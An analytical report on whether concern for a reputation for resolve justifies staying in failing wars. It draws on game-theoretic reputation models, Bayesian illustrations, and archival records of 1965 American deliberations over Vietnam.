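# Reputation for resolve as a reason states give for persisting in failing wars

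## What the argument says and what it must show

President Richard Nixon (1969) warned in *The Great Silent Majority*, his address on the Vietnam War, that defeat there would bring "a collapse of confidence in American leadership" around the world. This gave Americans a reason to keep fighting that went well beyond Vietnam. On this reasoning, if the United States left, other governments would see it as a country that gives up. The credibility argument is that a state should stay in a war because leaving would damage its reputation for resolve. The argument is not uniquely American. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2016) notes that Mikhail Gorbachev counted harm to the Soviet Union's reputation among the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan.

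Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether the argument is sound, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. Some hold that states acquire such reputations and that bad ones harm them. Others hold that foreign governments judge each dispute by the power and interests involved and give little weight to a state's record.

### Resolve, reputation and credibility

Resolve is how far a state will risk or bear war to get what it wants in a dispute. This combines two definitions from the literature. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online security policy magazine War on the Rocks, cites the political scientist Jonathan Mercer's definition, the extent to which a state will "risk war to achieve its objectives". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, note several rival definitions, including a willingness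 to endure costs. The difference matters when a war goes badly. A state nine years into a war has shown that it was willing to risk one, but its enemies care about how much more it will bear.

A reputation for resolve is what others believe about a state's resolve because of what it did in the past. A government's expectation that its neighbour will defend its own capital is not based on reputation, because it comes from the neighbour's obvious interest in keeping it and would be the same whatever the neighbour had done in earlier crises.

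A state's credibility is how likely others think it is to carry out a given threat or promise. Reputation is one possible source of credibility, along with power and interests. Many writers use the word more loosely. The historian Robert McMahon, quoted in Defense Priorities' *Why is the U.S. facing a "crisis of credibility"?* (2024), describes a "blend of resolve, reliability, believability, and decisiveness". A state can show some of these qualities without the others. Reason's *War Hawks' 'Credibility' Obsession Makes America Less Credible* (2026), an opinion article on American policy towards Iran, gives the example of June 2025, when Donald Trump agreed to talks with Iran, allowed Israel to attack a few days before the talks were due, and then joined the attack. Such conduct might well make American threats more believable, but it also gives an adversary less reason to think that a concession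 will bring peace.

*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review article, argues that scholars have studied reputation for resolve to the exclusion of other important types. This criticism applies to exits from wars, because a government that withdraws by the date it promised may look less resolute but more reliable.

A failing war is one that the people running it, or well-placed observers, judge unlikely to achieve its aims without unacceptable losses. They must have made that judgement at the time, because a government can act only on what it then believes. The credibility argument matters most in such wars. The war's aims can justify the fighting on their own while a government still expects to win, but reputation may be the main reason left once it doesn't.

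### Falling dominoes and doubting observers

People often confuse the credibility argument with the domino theory, the claim that one country's fall will bring down its neighbours. The image comes from Eisenhower's press conference of 7 April 1954. According to Vancouver Island University's *President Eisenhower Explains the Domino Theory, 1954*, Vietminh forces had by then encircled the French army at Dien Bien Phu, and France was pressing the United States to intervene. A reporter asked why Indochina mattered to the free world. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) first cited the region's tin, tungsten and rubber and the people who would pass under communist rule. He then described what he called the "falling domino" principle. If Indochina fell, he said, Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia might follow. The communist powers would then outflank the island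 chain of Japan, Formosa (Taiwan) and the Philippines, and threaten Australia and New Zealand. Japan would lose a region it needed for trade and would have to turn to the communist countries to live.

In that answer, Eisenhower was describing territory, populations, raw materials and markets, not anyone's opinion of American resolve. He also decided in the end not to intervene, and the French surrendered in early May, so he cannot have thought the principle settled the matter by itself.

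The credibility argument has a different origin, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling asked how the United States could persuade the Soviet Union that it would fight for places far from home. His answer relied on the interdependence of commitments, meaning that conduct in one dispute changes what others expect in unrelated ones. He argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another. If it backed out of Berlin or Formosa under duress, it would lose, above all, the Soviet belief that it would keep its word "elsewhere and subsequently".

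Schelling illustrated this with an imagined case. If the United States let the Soviets take California, then attacked them in full force when they tried to take Texas, the Soviets could "sue for breach of promise", he wrote, because by giving up California the Americans had virtually told them that Texas was theirs too. In his account, deterrence abroad often meant giving distant places some of California's status. He did not think a government could do this at will. Neither side fully controlled the other's expectations, and a Congress that passed a solemn resolution for every small territory "would cheapen the currency".

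Scholars disagree about how widely Schelling meant the idea to apply. *Selling Schelling Short* contends that his critics have turned remarks about the American–Soviet rivalry, in which two adversaries expected to face each other repeatedly, into a law for all states at all times. On this reading, reputation matters most between such repeat opponents and in closely similar crises with others. Schelling's chapter gives this reading considerable support, since he says outright that America's reputation with Soviet and Chinese leaders mattered most. But he also writes that defending India against China would preserve confidence in America's deterrent role as far away as Europe, so he had more than one audience in mind.

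The domino theory and the credibility argument therefore make different predictions. If Eisenhower was right, the danger spreads along borders, supply lines and trade routes, and neighbouring countries are most at risk. That danger would be just as great if every government were convinced of American resolve. If Schelling was right, distance gives no protection, and a retreat in Asia could prompt a challenge in Berlin even if every neighbour of the lost country stood firm. The remedies also differ, because a government that fears contagion can send aid and troops to neighbouring countries, while one that fears for its reputation has to change what foreign leaders think.

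Officials seldom separate the two. Right after his warning about worldwide confidence, Nixon quoted John F. Kennedy's 1963 remark that withdrawal would mean the collapse of South Vietnam and Southeast Asia, and added that Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson had reached "the same conclusion". But Eisenhower's 1954 answer had not been about worldwide confidence. Analysts also combine the two arguments. A paper from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, presents the domino theory as a claim about the credibility of America's anti-communist commitment.

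The domino theory and the credibility argument are understandably confused, because both can apply to the same event. If a neighbouring government changes sides because it has stopped believing in American protection, the domino falls through a loss of credibility. But a country's fall to guerrillas supplied from across the border is not evidence about reputation, so anyone who counts fallen neighbours as proof of the credibility argument has to show which of the two happened.

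### The four steps

For reputation to justify staying in a war, four things have to be true together. Each can fail while the others hold.

1. Observers (the adversaries, allies and third states that watch how a state behaves) read the exit as a sign of low resolve. They may not. A dispositional explanation puts conduct down to the actor's character, which carries over to new cases; a situational one puts it down to circumstances, which do not. An observer who thinks that the local ally was corrupt and the terrain hopeless has learned about the ally and the terrain.

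2. They apply that reading to other disputes. A Soviet leader could have decided that Americans lacked the will to fight on for Saigon and still have expected them to fight for West Germany, where they had far more at stake.

3. They act on it. A government that covets an island but has no ships to land troops will leave the island alone, however low its opinion of the defender. An ally may lose faith in its protector and stay, having nowhere else to go.

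4. The resulting loss exceeds the cost of staying. A state might face one extra border incident as a result of its withdrawal, and that would be a real loss, yet a small one beside another five years of war.

People who agree on the facts of an event can often still disagree about how to interpret it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who believe that reputation matters, give the example of Syria in 2013, where Barack Obama had declared chemical weapons a "red line" and then did not bomb when the Syrian government used them. One observer could conclude that Obama had backed down, and another that his threat had forced Syria to agree to dismantle its chemical arsenal.

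People who argue about reputation most often neglect to ask whether the reputation gained is worth the losses, perhaps because the two have no common unit. Schelling judged the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea "undoubtedly worth it" for its effect on Soviet expectations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo call losses on that scale exorbitant for the United States of 2016, which in their view had no adversary comparable to the Soviet Union. They add that a state with commitments in several regions still has more to gain from a good reputation than most, since it cannot station enough forces everywhere. So two people can agree completely on how observers think and behave and still disagree about whether to leave a war.

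Leaders in a failing war no longer expect to win, so the realistic alternative to leaving now is usually leaving later. Suppose that leaving does damage *R* to the state's reputation, that another year of fighting does harm *C*, and that the extra year has a probability *p* of rescuing the war. If the rescue fails, the state leaves anyway and suffers *R*. The extra year therefore prevents *p* × *R* of damage on average, and reputation alone justifies it only if *p* × *R* is greater than *C*. With a one-in-ten chance of rescue, the damage from leaving would have to be more than ten times the harm from another year of fighting.

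This is a simplification. A later exit might do less harm than an early one because the state has fought harder by then, or more harm because it has made more promises. Delay also has some value if a dangerous challenger is waiting for a signal this year and will have lost its chance by next year. A defender of staying can appeal to any of these possibilities, but has to give a reason to think it applies, beyond showing that leaving would be damaging.

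### Leaving a war and backing down before one

Much of the argument over credibility concerns threats that a state did not carry out. Schelling's chapter discusses Berlin and Formosa, places from which the United States might have retreated under pressure without a war. *Selling Schelling Short* quotes Secretary of State John Kerry, who was also speaking of a threat when he said in 2013 that following through in Syria "matters deeply to the credibility" of the United States. A state that yields before using force has suffered almost no losses, and observers learn that it preferred giving way to fighting at all.

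A state that withdraws after years of combat gives observers more evidence about its resolve, including evidence of its limits. Suppose observers could measure the losses a state will accept on a scale from 0 to 100. A state that backs down before the first shot reveals a figure near 0. One that fights until its losses reach 60 and then withdraws reveals that it would accept at least 60 for that particular stake, but not much more.

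Whether the state's reputation rises or falls then depends on what observers believed beforehand. If they expected it to quit at 20, they should now think it tougher. If they thought it would never quit, they will learn that it has a limit, and a patient enemy elsewhere may conclude that holding out is enough to win. The effect also depends on which of the two definitions of resolve is used. A long and costly defeat is strong evidence of resolve under Mercer's definition, which is about risking war, but under a definition based on endurance it shows the point at which the state's endurance ran out.

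Evidence about states that back down without fighting therefore does not automatically apply to states that leave failing wars. The harm to a state's reputation might be smaller, because the state has already shown that it will fight and take losses. It might conceivably be larger, because a long war draws more attention than a quiet concession and the government has usually spent years saying publicly how much depends on the war.

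### Credibility abroad and credibility at home

"Credibility" can also refer to citizens' trust in their own leaders. Early in his November 1969 address (reproduced on GovInfo, the US government's publications site), Nixon said that many Americans had "lost confidence in what their Government has told them" about Vietnam. A little later he warned of lost confidence in American leadership throughout the world, which concerns what foreign governments expect of the United States.

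A leader can have good reason to fear the domestic consequences of ending a war even when foreign governments would hardly react. Voters may punish a president who loses, and rivals may ask what the dead died for. Neither damages the state's reputation for resolve, but a leader may cite the country's credibility because it sounds better than concern about re-election. Leaders can also invoke credibility in public without worrying about it in private. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) opens with the observation that politicians frequently use reputational arguments to win support for their foreign policies. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo grant that such appeals are sometimes rhetoric, but regard the concern as clearly sincere in the American commitment to Vietnam and in the Soviet war in Afghanistan. A sincere fear can still be mistaken, so the losing government's beliefs are not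 evidence of what observers think of it.

Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the argument. Archives can show how officials explained another state's retreat and whether they mentioned it when the next dispute arose. Even if they didn't mention it, the retreat may have influenced them, because officials in a crisis have newer information to discuss and may have absorbed the older lesson long before. Statistics on many disputes can show whether states that back down face more challenges afterwards, but not what the challengers were thinking. Experiments can isolate how people interpret a retreat, but the participants are not deciding whether to start a war.

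## Formal models of fighting for a reputation

According to the credibility argument, fighting now prevents challenges later. Game theorists have asked whether this can work when everyone reasons carefully, including the rivals the fight is meant to deter. Most of their models come from economics and describe price wars between shops, but a firm with branches in many towns faces much the same problem as a state with many commitments. No single challenge may be worth a fight, but giving way once may invite all the others.

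### The chain-store problem

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain store that faces one potential competitor in each of its towns. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each knows what happened to the earlier ones. If a competitor enters, the chain can either share that market or start a price war that costs both of them money. The equivalent among states is a defender with twenty commitments that faces twenty challengers one after another, when everybody knows that there are twenty.

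The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) gives each round of the game the following payoffs, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 0 | *a* |
| Challenger attacks, defender yields | *b* | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, defender fights | *b* − 1 | −1 |

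A challenger is better off attacking only if the defender will yield, so the defender wants challengers to believe that it will fight.

The twentieth and last challenger attacks because it knows that the defender has no later challengers to deter and will yield. Since the twentieth will attack whatever happens, fighting the nineteenth would hurt the defender without deterring anyone, so the defender would yield to the nineteenth as well. The nineteenth can work this out, so it also attacks. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth challenger, and so on back to the first, so every challenger attacks and the defender never fights.

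The defender's record does not change this. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the defender had fought all of the first nineteen challengers, the twentieth would still expect it to yield, because the twentieth is certain of what the defender wants.

The argument also depends on there being a last challenger. Milgrom and Roberts show that if challengers keep coming for ever and the defender cares enough about the future, there can be an equilibrium in which the defender fights every time and challengers hold back. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone.) But there is also an equilibrium in which the defender never fights and every challenger attacks, so an endless series of challengers doesn't guarantee that the defender will fight for a reputation.

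Selten thought that well-informed people would not behave as the theory required, and he took this as a sign that a theory of human decisions needed to allow for limited rationality. He did not offer his result as advice, and he warned readers not to mistake the chain store game for a model of a real situation.

### How a small doubt changes the result

Kreps and Wilson kept the payoffs and the fixed number of rounds but made the challengers slightly unsure about the defender. It is probably irresolute, with the payoffs in the table, but there is a small chance that it is resolute, meaning that it would rather fight than yield even with nobody watching. Only the defender knows which it is, so the challengers have only its actions to judge by.

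Suppose that *b* is one half, so a challenger attacks only if it thinks the defender is at least as likely to yield as to fight, and that the challengers initially believe there is a 0.1 chance that the defender is resolute. The last challenger knows that an irresolute defender will yield to it, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance of resolve is above 1/2. The threshold for the second-last challenger is lower, at 1/4, because even an irresolute defender might fight it to deter the last one. The threshold is 1/8 for the third-last challenger, 1/16 for the fourth-last, and in general *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of challengers left, including the current one.

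Since the 0.1 chance that the defender is resolute is more than 1/16, every challenger up to and including the fourth-last holds back. The third-last attacks, because 0.1 is less than 1/8. A resolute defender fights it, and an irresolute one fights with a probability of one in three. The challengers expect a fight with probability 0.4 (0.1 from the resolute type and 0.3 from the irresolute), so a fight raises the chance that the defender is resolute to 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. At that level, the second-last challenger does equally well by attacking or holding back. If it attacks and the defender fights, the chance rises to 0.5. If the defender yields even once, the chance falls to zero and every remaining challenger attacks.

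Even a very small chance that the defender is resolute can deter challengers. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough as long as more than ten rounds remain. An irresolute defender would fight in those early rounds because yielding would show all later challengers that it is irresolute.

Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result from a different doubt. Their challengers see a small chance that the defender follows a rule, such as always fighting, instead of calculating. They worked out how often challengers would test a defender that did always fight. If even the keenest challenger attacks only when it thinks the chance of a fight is below a quarter, the defender will be tested at most four times when the doubt is one in a thousand, and at most fourteen times when it is one in a billion, however many challengers there are. They also found that a reputation is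 worth more when its owner can use it sooner and more often.

Challengers can also be deterred by doubt about what other challengers know. Paul Milgrom suggested to Kreps and Wilson a case in which all the challengers know that the defender is irresolute, but none is sure that the others know. The defender may then fight one challenger to appear resolute to the rest, and each challenger, expecting this, stays away.

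These results show that fighting for a reputation can be rational in principle, but they give much less support to any particular war, for two reasons. First, the modellers chose how much initial doubt there was about the defender's resolve. Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had "loaded the deck" by making reputation so easy to shatter, and they suspected that a theorist who chose the initial doubt cleverly enough could get any result. Second, a government may value the future too little for the war to be worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson found that an irresolute defender yields at the first attack if it values each round at less than 1 ÷ (*a* + 1) of the one before. If fighting a war loses four times as much as deterring one challenge gains, *a* is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.8. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year and expects a serious challenge every five years values each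 round at about 0.77 of the one before, so the war isn't worth fighting even if winning a reputation would stop every later challenge.

The models also simplify the challenger's choice. In the table, a challenger that holds back gets 0 for certain, whereas a real government has to trust the defender to leave it alone. Myerson argues in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* that a great power therefore needs a reputation for restraint as well as resolve, since threats are useless unless adversaries believe they will do better by behaving well.

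### When the enemy will not give up either

A chain store meets each competitor once, but a state in a long war faces the same enemy year after year. Kreps and Wilson also modelled this situation, with a defender who knows that the challenger might gain from attacking even if the defender fights back. Because each side is now unsure about the other, the game becomes a war of attrition in which each suffers losses by continuing and hopes that the other will stop first.

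An irresolute defender loses 1 for each year it fights. If the challenger gives up, the defender gains *a* for each year left. Fighting on is worthwhile only if the chance that the challenger gives up in the coming year, multiplied by the total gain, is at least 1. If *a* is 2 and ten years are left, the gain is 20, so a 5% chance is enough. With two years left, the gain is 4, and the chance must be at least 25%.

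In this equilibrium, an irresolute side expects to do as well by fighting on as by giving up at once, so it can rationally do either. The longer the fighting lasts, the more convinced each side becomes that the other is resolute. A side that becomes certain of this should give in immediately.

A government in a failing war is usually almost certain that the enemy will bear the fighting for longer than it will. It then has no reason to continue within the two-sided contest. Reputation can still justify the war only if observers outside it would learn something new about the state from its withdrawal.

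### How much leaving reveals

In Kreps and Wilson's models a resolute defender never yields, so one concession proves that a defender is irresolute. But real states with plenty of resolve sometimes leave wars. They may decide that the aim is out of reach or that they need the troops for something more important. Treisman (2004) built the second possibility into a model of a state with limited resources and many possible enemies. Fighting one enemy may improve the state's reputation, but it also uses up resources the state would need to fight or deter the next. The loss of resources often outweighs the gain in reputation, so even highly resolved states sometimes give way, a strategy he calls "rational appeasement". Observers who understand this do not take giving way as proof that a state lacks resolve.

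Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much leaving a failing war can damage a state's reputation for resolve. Suppose observers think a state has a 0.4 chance of being resolute, and that resolute states leave such a war 10% of the time and irresolute states 50% of the time. Of 100 such states, 40 are resolute, and 4 of those leave. The other 60 are irresolute, and 30 of those leave. Only 4 of the 34 states that leave are resolute, so if the state leaves, observers lower their estimate from 0.4 to about 0.12.

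Now suppose that the war is plainly hopeless, and that 60% of resolute states and 90% of irresolute ones would leave it. Of the same 100 states, 24 resolute and 54 irresolute ones leave. Since 24 of those 78 are resolute, the belief that a state is resolute falls only to about 0.31 when it leaves. Leaving a hopeless war reveals little about resolve when most resolute states would leave it too. Jonathan Mercer reaches a similar conclusion from psychology rather than calculation.

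A supporter of staying could fairly reply that the gap between observers' belief that a state is resolute after it stays and after it leaves is nearly the same in both wars, at a little over 0.4. In the hopeless war only 22 of the 100 states stay, and 16 of them are resolute, so staying raises the belief to about 0.73, compared with only about 0.55 in the first war. Most of the gap in the hopeless war comes from credit for staying, while most of the gap in the first war comes from blame for leaving.

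But that credit goes to states that stay in the war until it ends. A government that expects to leave next year will soon join the states that quit, and can only hope that leaving later looks better than leaving early. Observers might also attribute its persistence to poor judgement, which the calculation leaves out because it distinguishes states only by resolve.

### Whether resolve carries over

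The chain-store models give the defender the same character in every round, so they assume the second of the four steps, from one dispute to another. For the same reason, Kreps and Wilson's basic model gives the same result whether the defender meets twenty different challengers or one challenger twenty times. *Selling Schelling Short*, by contrast, holds that reputation matters most between the same two opponents.

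In the working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Sartori (2016) drops this assumption. Her model has two disputes. In each, a challenger makes an offer and the defender either accepts it or fights. A defender that is resolute in the first dispute may not be in the second. If resolve changes too much in between, the second challenger learns nothing useful from the first dispute, and no reputation forms.

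Reputations also fail to form when a state's resolve hardly changes from one dispute to the next. Fighting earns a defender a reputation for resolve only if an irresolute defender would have accepted the challenger's offer. But an irresolute defender that expects to be just as irresolute next time has much to gain from a false reputation, and the challenger won't offer enough to make it give up that chance, so it rejects the offer too. Reputations form most readily when disputes are related but not identical. They are also more likely to form when the same two states expect to meet again, because the challenger can then use what it learns about the defender and so has more reason to test it.

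A state that leaves a failing war should therefore expect most of the harm to its reputation to show up in similar disputes.

### A rule for staying or leaving

A government can't wait for theorists to agree on the right model. Rosenthal, in a 1981 paper on the chain-store paradox, proposed treating such games as one-player decision problems, in which the player assigns its own probabilities to what the others will do and chooses accordingly. The following rule illustrates this approach for a failing war. The rule and its numbers were invented for this report.

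Let *q* be the chance that staying succeeds, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of staying. Let *L* be the loss from a later challenge. Leaving now raises the chance of such a challenge by *D1*, and leaving later, after the attempt has failed, raises it by *D2*. A government that leaves now loses *D1* × *L* on average. One that stays pays *C*, gains *V* with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves later and loses *D2* × *L*. Staying is better if

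*qV* + [*D1* − (1 − *q*)*D2*]*L* > *C*.

Suppose that staying has a one-in-ten chance of success (*q* = 0.1), success is worth 10, a challenge would reduce the government's payoff by 50 and staying reduces it by 5. Leaving now raises the chance of a challenge by 0.2. If leaving later would also raise it by 0.2, the expected benefit of staying is 1 + (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2) × 50 = 2. That is less than 5, so the government should leave. If leaving later would raise it by only 0.05, the expected benefit is 1 + (0.2 − 0.9 × 0.05) × 50 = 8.75, and the government should stay.

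The two cases differ only in how much delay reduces the damage from leaving. With these numbers, the government should stay only if delay brings the increase down from 0.2 to below about 0.13. If observers won't think any better of a later exit, and success has no value apart from reputation, the rule reduces to the earlier comparison of the cost of another year with the chance of rescue times the damage from leaving.

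The argument for delay does not work indefinitely. Suppose the year in the second case passes without success. Leaving at that point raises the chance of a challenge by only 0.05. Even if one more year would remove the damage altogether, the left side is 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5, which is less than the cost of 5, so the government should leave after one year. If its officials make the same case every year, either delay isn't reducing the damage as they said it would or they haven't redone the calculation.

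Kreps and Wilson thought a weakness of Rosenthal's approach was that the player's guesses about others' behaviour were arbitrary. The same problem applies here to *D1* and *D2*. Statistical studies of states that back down can inform them but can't supply them for a particular war. Kreps and Wilson conceded that their own assumptions about what the challengers know were also arbitrary.

### Should observers discount a fight for show?

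The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that if observers know a state is fighting to impress them, they should discount what they see. When a government announces that a distant country matters little in itself, but that it must fight there for the sake of its credibility, observers learn how it acts when it thinks they are watching, and they may learn nothing about how much it cares.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, fighting preserves a defender's reputation even though observers discount it as evidence of resolve. Both resolute and irresolute defenders would fight in the early rounds, so a fight leaves the challengers' beliefs unchanged. The defender fights because yielding would convince them that it was irresolute. The same thing can happen in the Bayes example. Suppose that irresolute states have learned to imitate resolute ones, so that 90% of them stay in wars of a certain kind,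 along with 98% of resolute states. Staying then raises the estimated probability that a state is resolute only from 0.4 to 0.42, while leaving still cuts it to 0.12. Jervis's point holds for the credit a state gets for fighting, but the state may still have to fight to avoid being thought irresolute.

A challenger may not care why the defender fights. If a state will fight to appear resolute as long as others are watching, and they will still be watching next year, it will resist an attack then.

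Both replies are weaker for a failing war. The first holds only if resolute states very seldom leave, but many of them do when a war is plainly hopeless. Jervis's objection is also stronger when the later stakes are far larger than the present ones, because then even an irresolute state has a strong reason to act resolute. Sartori applies this to Korea. She argues that American leaders were unlikely to earn a reputation for resolve by fighting there insofar as they did so with crises in Europe in mind, whereas Schelling thought the opposite.

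### Does anarchy make the record irrelevant?

Shiping Tang made a more sweeping objection in a 2005 article. International politics is anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their promises. A government that wrongly assumes an enemy is weak or an ally is reliable may endanger its country's survival. Tang argued that prudent governments therefore assume the worst regardless of how other states have behaved in the past, and treat adversaries as resolute and allies as likely to desert them. If so, leaving a war does not hurt a state's reputation, because its enemies will still assume that it would fight and its allies were not counting on it in the first place.

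Under Bayes' rule, this means that observers assign a probability of 1 to an adversary being resolved and 0 to an ally being resolved, and no evidence can change a belief that starts at either value. If observers are less than certain, a state's past behavior can change their beliefs, and the chain-store models suggest that even slight doubt can change what challengers do. Governments that were certain of their adversaries' resolve would also rarely challenge them. Yet Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Sartori argues that Britain's conduct over its other former colonies had given it a reputation for lacking resolve over the islands. That reputation was wrong, since Britain fought, but Argentina had not assumed that its adversary was resolved.

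A milder version of Tang's argument is harder to dismiss. Governments with much to lose do insure themselves by keeping forces that would be adequate if the adversary turned out to be resolute or the ally stayed at home. An ally that has already done this has less reason to change course when its protector leaves a war somewhere else. This makes *D1* smaller in the decision rule, which weakens the case for staying. But assuming the worst can also lead a losing government to keep fighting. If it can't be sure how observers will interpret its exit, it may plan for the most damaging interpretation, even when most of them would have thought no less of it for leaving.

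## What governments wrote and said in wars that were going badly

If a government fears that others will put the worst interpretation on its exit from a war, its confidential papers should show that fear. American officials expressed it many times in such papers in 1965, when the war in Vietnam was going badly and President Lyndon Johnson had to choose between a much larger war and some way out.

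### McNaughton's percentages

In *Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam*, a draft memorandum dated 24 March 1965, Assistant Secretary of Defense John McNaughton told his superior, Robert McNamara, that the situation was "bad and deteriorating". He saw three possible remedies, which were bombing North Vietnam until its will broke, sending large numbers of American troops, or negotiating a way out. The government had so far rejected all three, and it had rejected negotiation because humiliation was likely to follow. McNaughton then gave each American aim a weight.

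| Weight | Aim |
|---|---|
| 70% | Avoid a humiliating defeat, for the sake of America's "reputation as a guarantor" |
| 20% | Keep South Vietnam, and then neighbouring territory, out of Chinese hands |
| 10% | Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better, freer life |

He added that helping a friend was not one of the aims.

McNaughton did not explain how he had arrived at the figures, so they are best read as a ranking. Unlike most officials, he separated the domino theory from the credibility argument, and he gave credibility far more weight. A "guarantor", the word he used, protects those it has promised to protect, so he was worried about America's reliability as well as its resolve.

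McNaughton wrote that however badly Southeast Asia went over the next one to three years, the United States had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its word, "taken risks, gotten bloodied" and done the enemy great harm. On this view the United States could lose South Vietnam, as a good doctor can lose a patient, and keep much of its reputation, provided that other governments had seen it try. This is an argument for fighting for a while before leaving, and it holds only if a later exit does much less harm than an early one. McNaughton did not say how much fighting would be enough. He also warned that American troops, once they had arrived, would be difficult to withdraw "without admitting defeat". Sending them to make a later exit respectable would therefore also make that exit more conspicuous.

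McNaughton had ideas for limiting the damage if the war failed anyway. Officials could give observers a situational explanation for the defeat by publicising the "uniqueness and congenital impossibility" of the South Vietnamese case, pointing to its long, porous borders, its lack of administrators and the mess the French had left. They could use the next coup in Saigon, or the next outburst against the Americans, as an occasion to leave. They could also draw attention elsewhere, for instance by strengthening Thailand or starting an anti-poverty programme for poor countries. He still thought that an exit negotiated at that moment would almost certainly end in humiliation, but he plainly believed the United States could influence what observers concluded.

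*The Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, quotes McNaughton's percentages as the starkest statement of a common fear. According to the text in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, "humiliation", or a phrase with the same meaning, appears in countless memoranda from the spring and summer of 1965.

### Johnson and Ball on the worse blow

Fear of damaging a country's reputation could also be a reason to leave a war early. *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet Nam*, a paper by Under Secretary of State George Ball reproduced by Teaching American History, starts from the premise that "we are losing the war" and argues that those who wanted to send combat troops bore the burden of proof. In a passage quoted in *The Pentagon Papers*, Ball warned that the United States would soon be too deeply involved to stop short of its full objectives without national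 humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than achieving those objectives.

On 21 July 1965, Johnson listened to Ball's objections to McNamara's proposal to raise the American force from about 75,000 to 175,000. The presidential aide Jack Valenti took notes by hand, and his transcript is in the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*. Ball told the president that the United States could not win and that a long war would "disclose our weakness, not our strength". He proposed making demands that the Saigon government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He said that South Vietnam would then come under Hanoi's control.

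Johnson objected that other countries would call Uncle Sam a "paper tiger" if the United States withdrew, and asked whether it wouldn't lose credibility by "breaking the word of three presidents". Ball replied that it would be a worse blow if the mightiest power in the world proved "unable to defeat guerrillas". Johnson asked whether this meant Ball was not basically troubled by what the world would say. Ball answered that it would be a "vastly different story" if the United States were helping a country with a stable, viable government.

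That answer challenges the first of the four steps, because it implies that observers would blame the exit on Saigon's weakness rather than on a lack of American resolve. Ball also challenged the second step. He said that America's allies in Western Europe cared about their own security, and that troops in Berlin mattered to it while troops in Vietnam did not. He did expect leaving to cause problems, mainly in Thailand but also in South Korea and Taiwan.

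The two men were partly worried about different reputations, since Johnson feared that the United States would look unwilling to keep its word and Ball feared that it would look unable to win. A Soviet leader thinking about Berlin might care a great deal about American willingness and very little about skill in jungle warfare, so Ball did not fully answer Johnson's worry with his point about the "worse blow". Ball's stronger point was that staying offered little protection, because if the war was going to fail anyway, the United States would break its word later and look incapable too.

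Most of the others in the room sided with Johnson. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that if the communist world found the United States would not see its commitment through, he did not know "where they will stay their hand". Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, thought leaving would make a third world war more likely and compared it to the indolence of the democracies at Munich. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, complained that Ball's course was a radical switch from everything the government had said and done.

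Japan was the only foreign country for which anyone at the meeting offered anything like evidence of what the government thought. Ball, relying on Ambassador Edwin Reischauer, said that the Japanese saw the United States as propping up a lifeless regime and would prefer it to cut its losses. Lodge answered that Prime Minister Sato was "totally in agreement" with American actions. Ball and Lodge could both be right, because a government can approve of an ally's war without losing faith in the ally when the war ends. Nobody at the meeting asked whether Sato would lose faith in the United States.

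### What the CIA expected

The CIA had examined the consequences of defeat a year before that meeting. American officials based their 1964 policy on the expectation that without success in South Vietnam, almost all of Southeast Asia would probably fall to the communists, come to terms with them or pass to other hostile forces, according to Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*. They expected even the Philippines to become shaky.

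The CIA's Board of National Estimates, under Sherman Kent, disagreed. In *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (9 June 1964), the board told the agency's director that no other country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall to communism quickly if South Vietnam and Laos did. Any further spread would take time, and events might turn against the communists meanwhile. The board expected Taiwan to hold firm and Japan to make no major change of policy. It also thought the United States could probably still use its island bases to deter open aggression by China and North Vietnam.

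But the board judged that defeat would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East, above all because the United States had committed itself so publicly to preventing it. Defeat would "seriously debase the credibility of US will and capability" to contain communism elsewhere in the area. Enemies would be encouraged, Thailand would almost certainly move towards neutrality, and Indonesia would become bolder in its campaign against Malaysia. Kent's analysts expected defeat to affect every government in the region at once, rather than bring them down one after another. Their judgment can be cited against the domino theory, but they took the first two steps of the credibility argument seriously, at least within the Far East.

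They added that how far countries moved away from the United States would depend significantly on what it did next. They were also assuming a clear-cut communist victory, with American forces gone. They expected a more gradual defeat, perhaps through a neutralist government, to have similar but milder effects.

Senior officials had the chance to read the CIA memorandum. An attached State Department note shows that William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, had it added to the papers for a meeting in Rusk's conference room on 15 June. Johnson's advisers had a forecast that only partly supported them, and in July 1965 Rusk was still saying that he did not know where the communists would stop.

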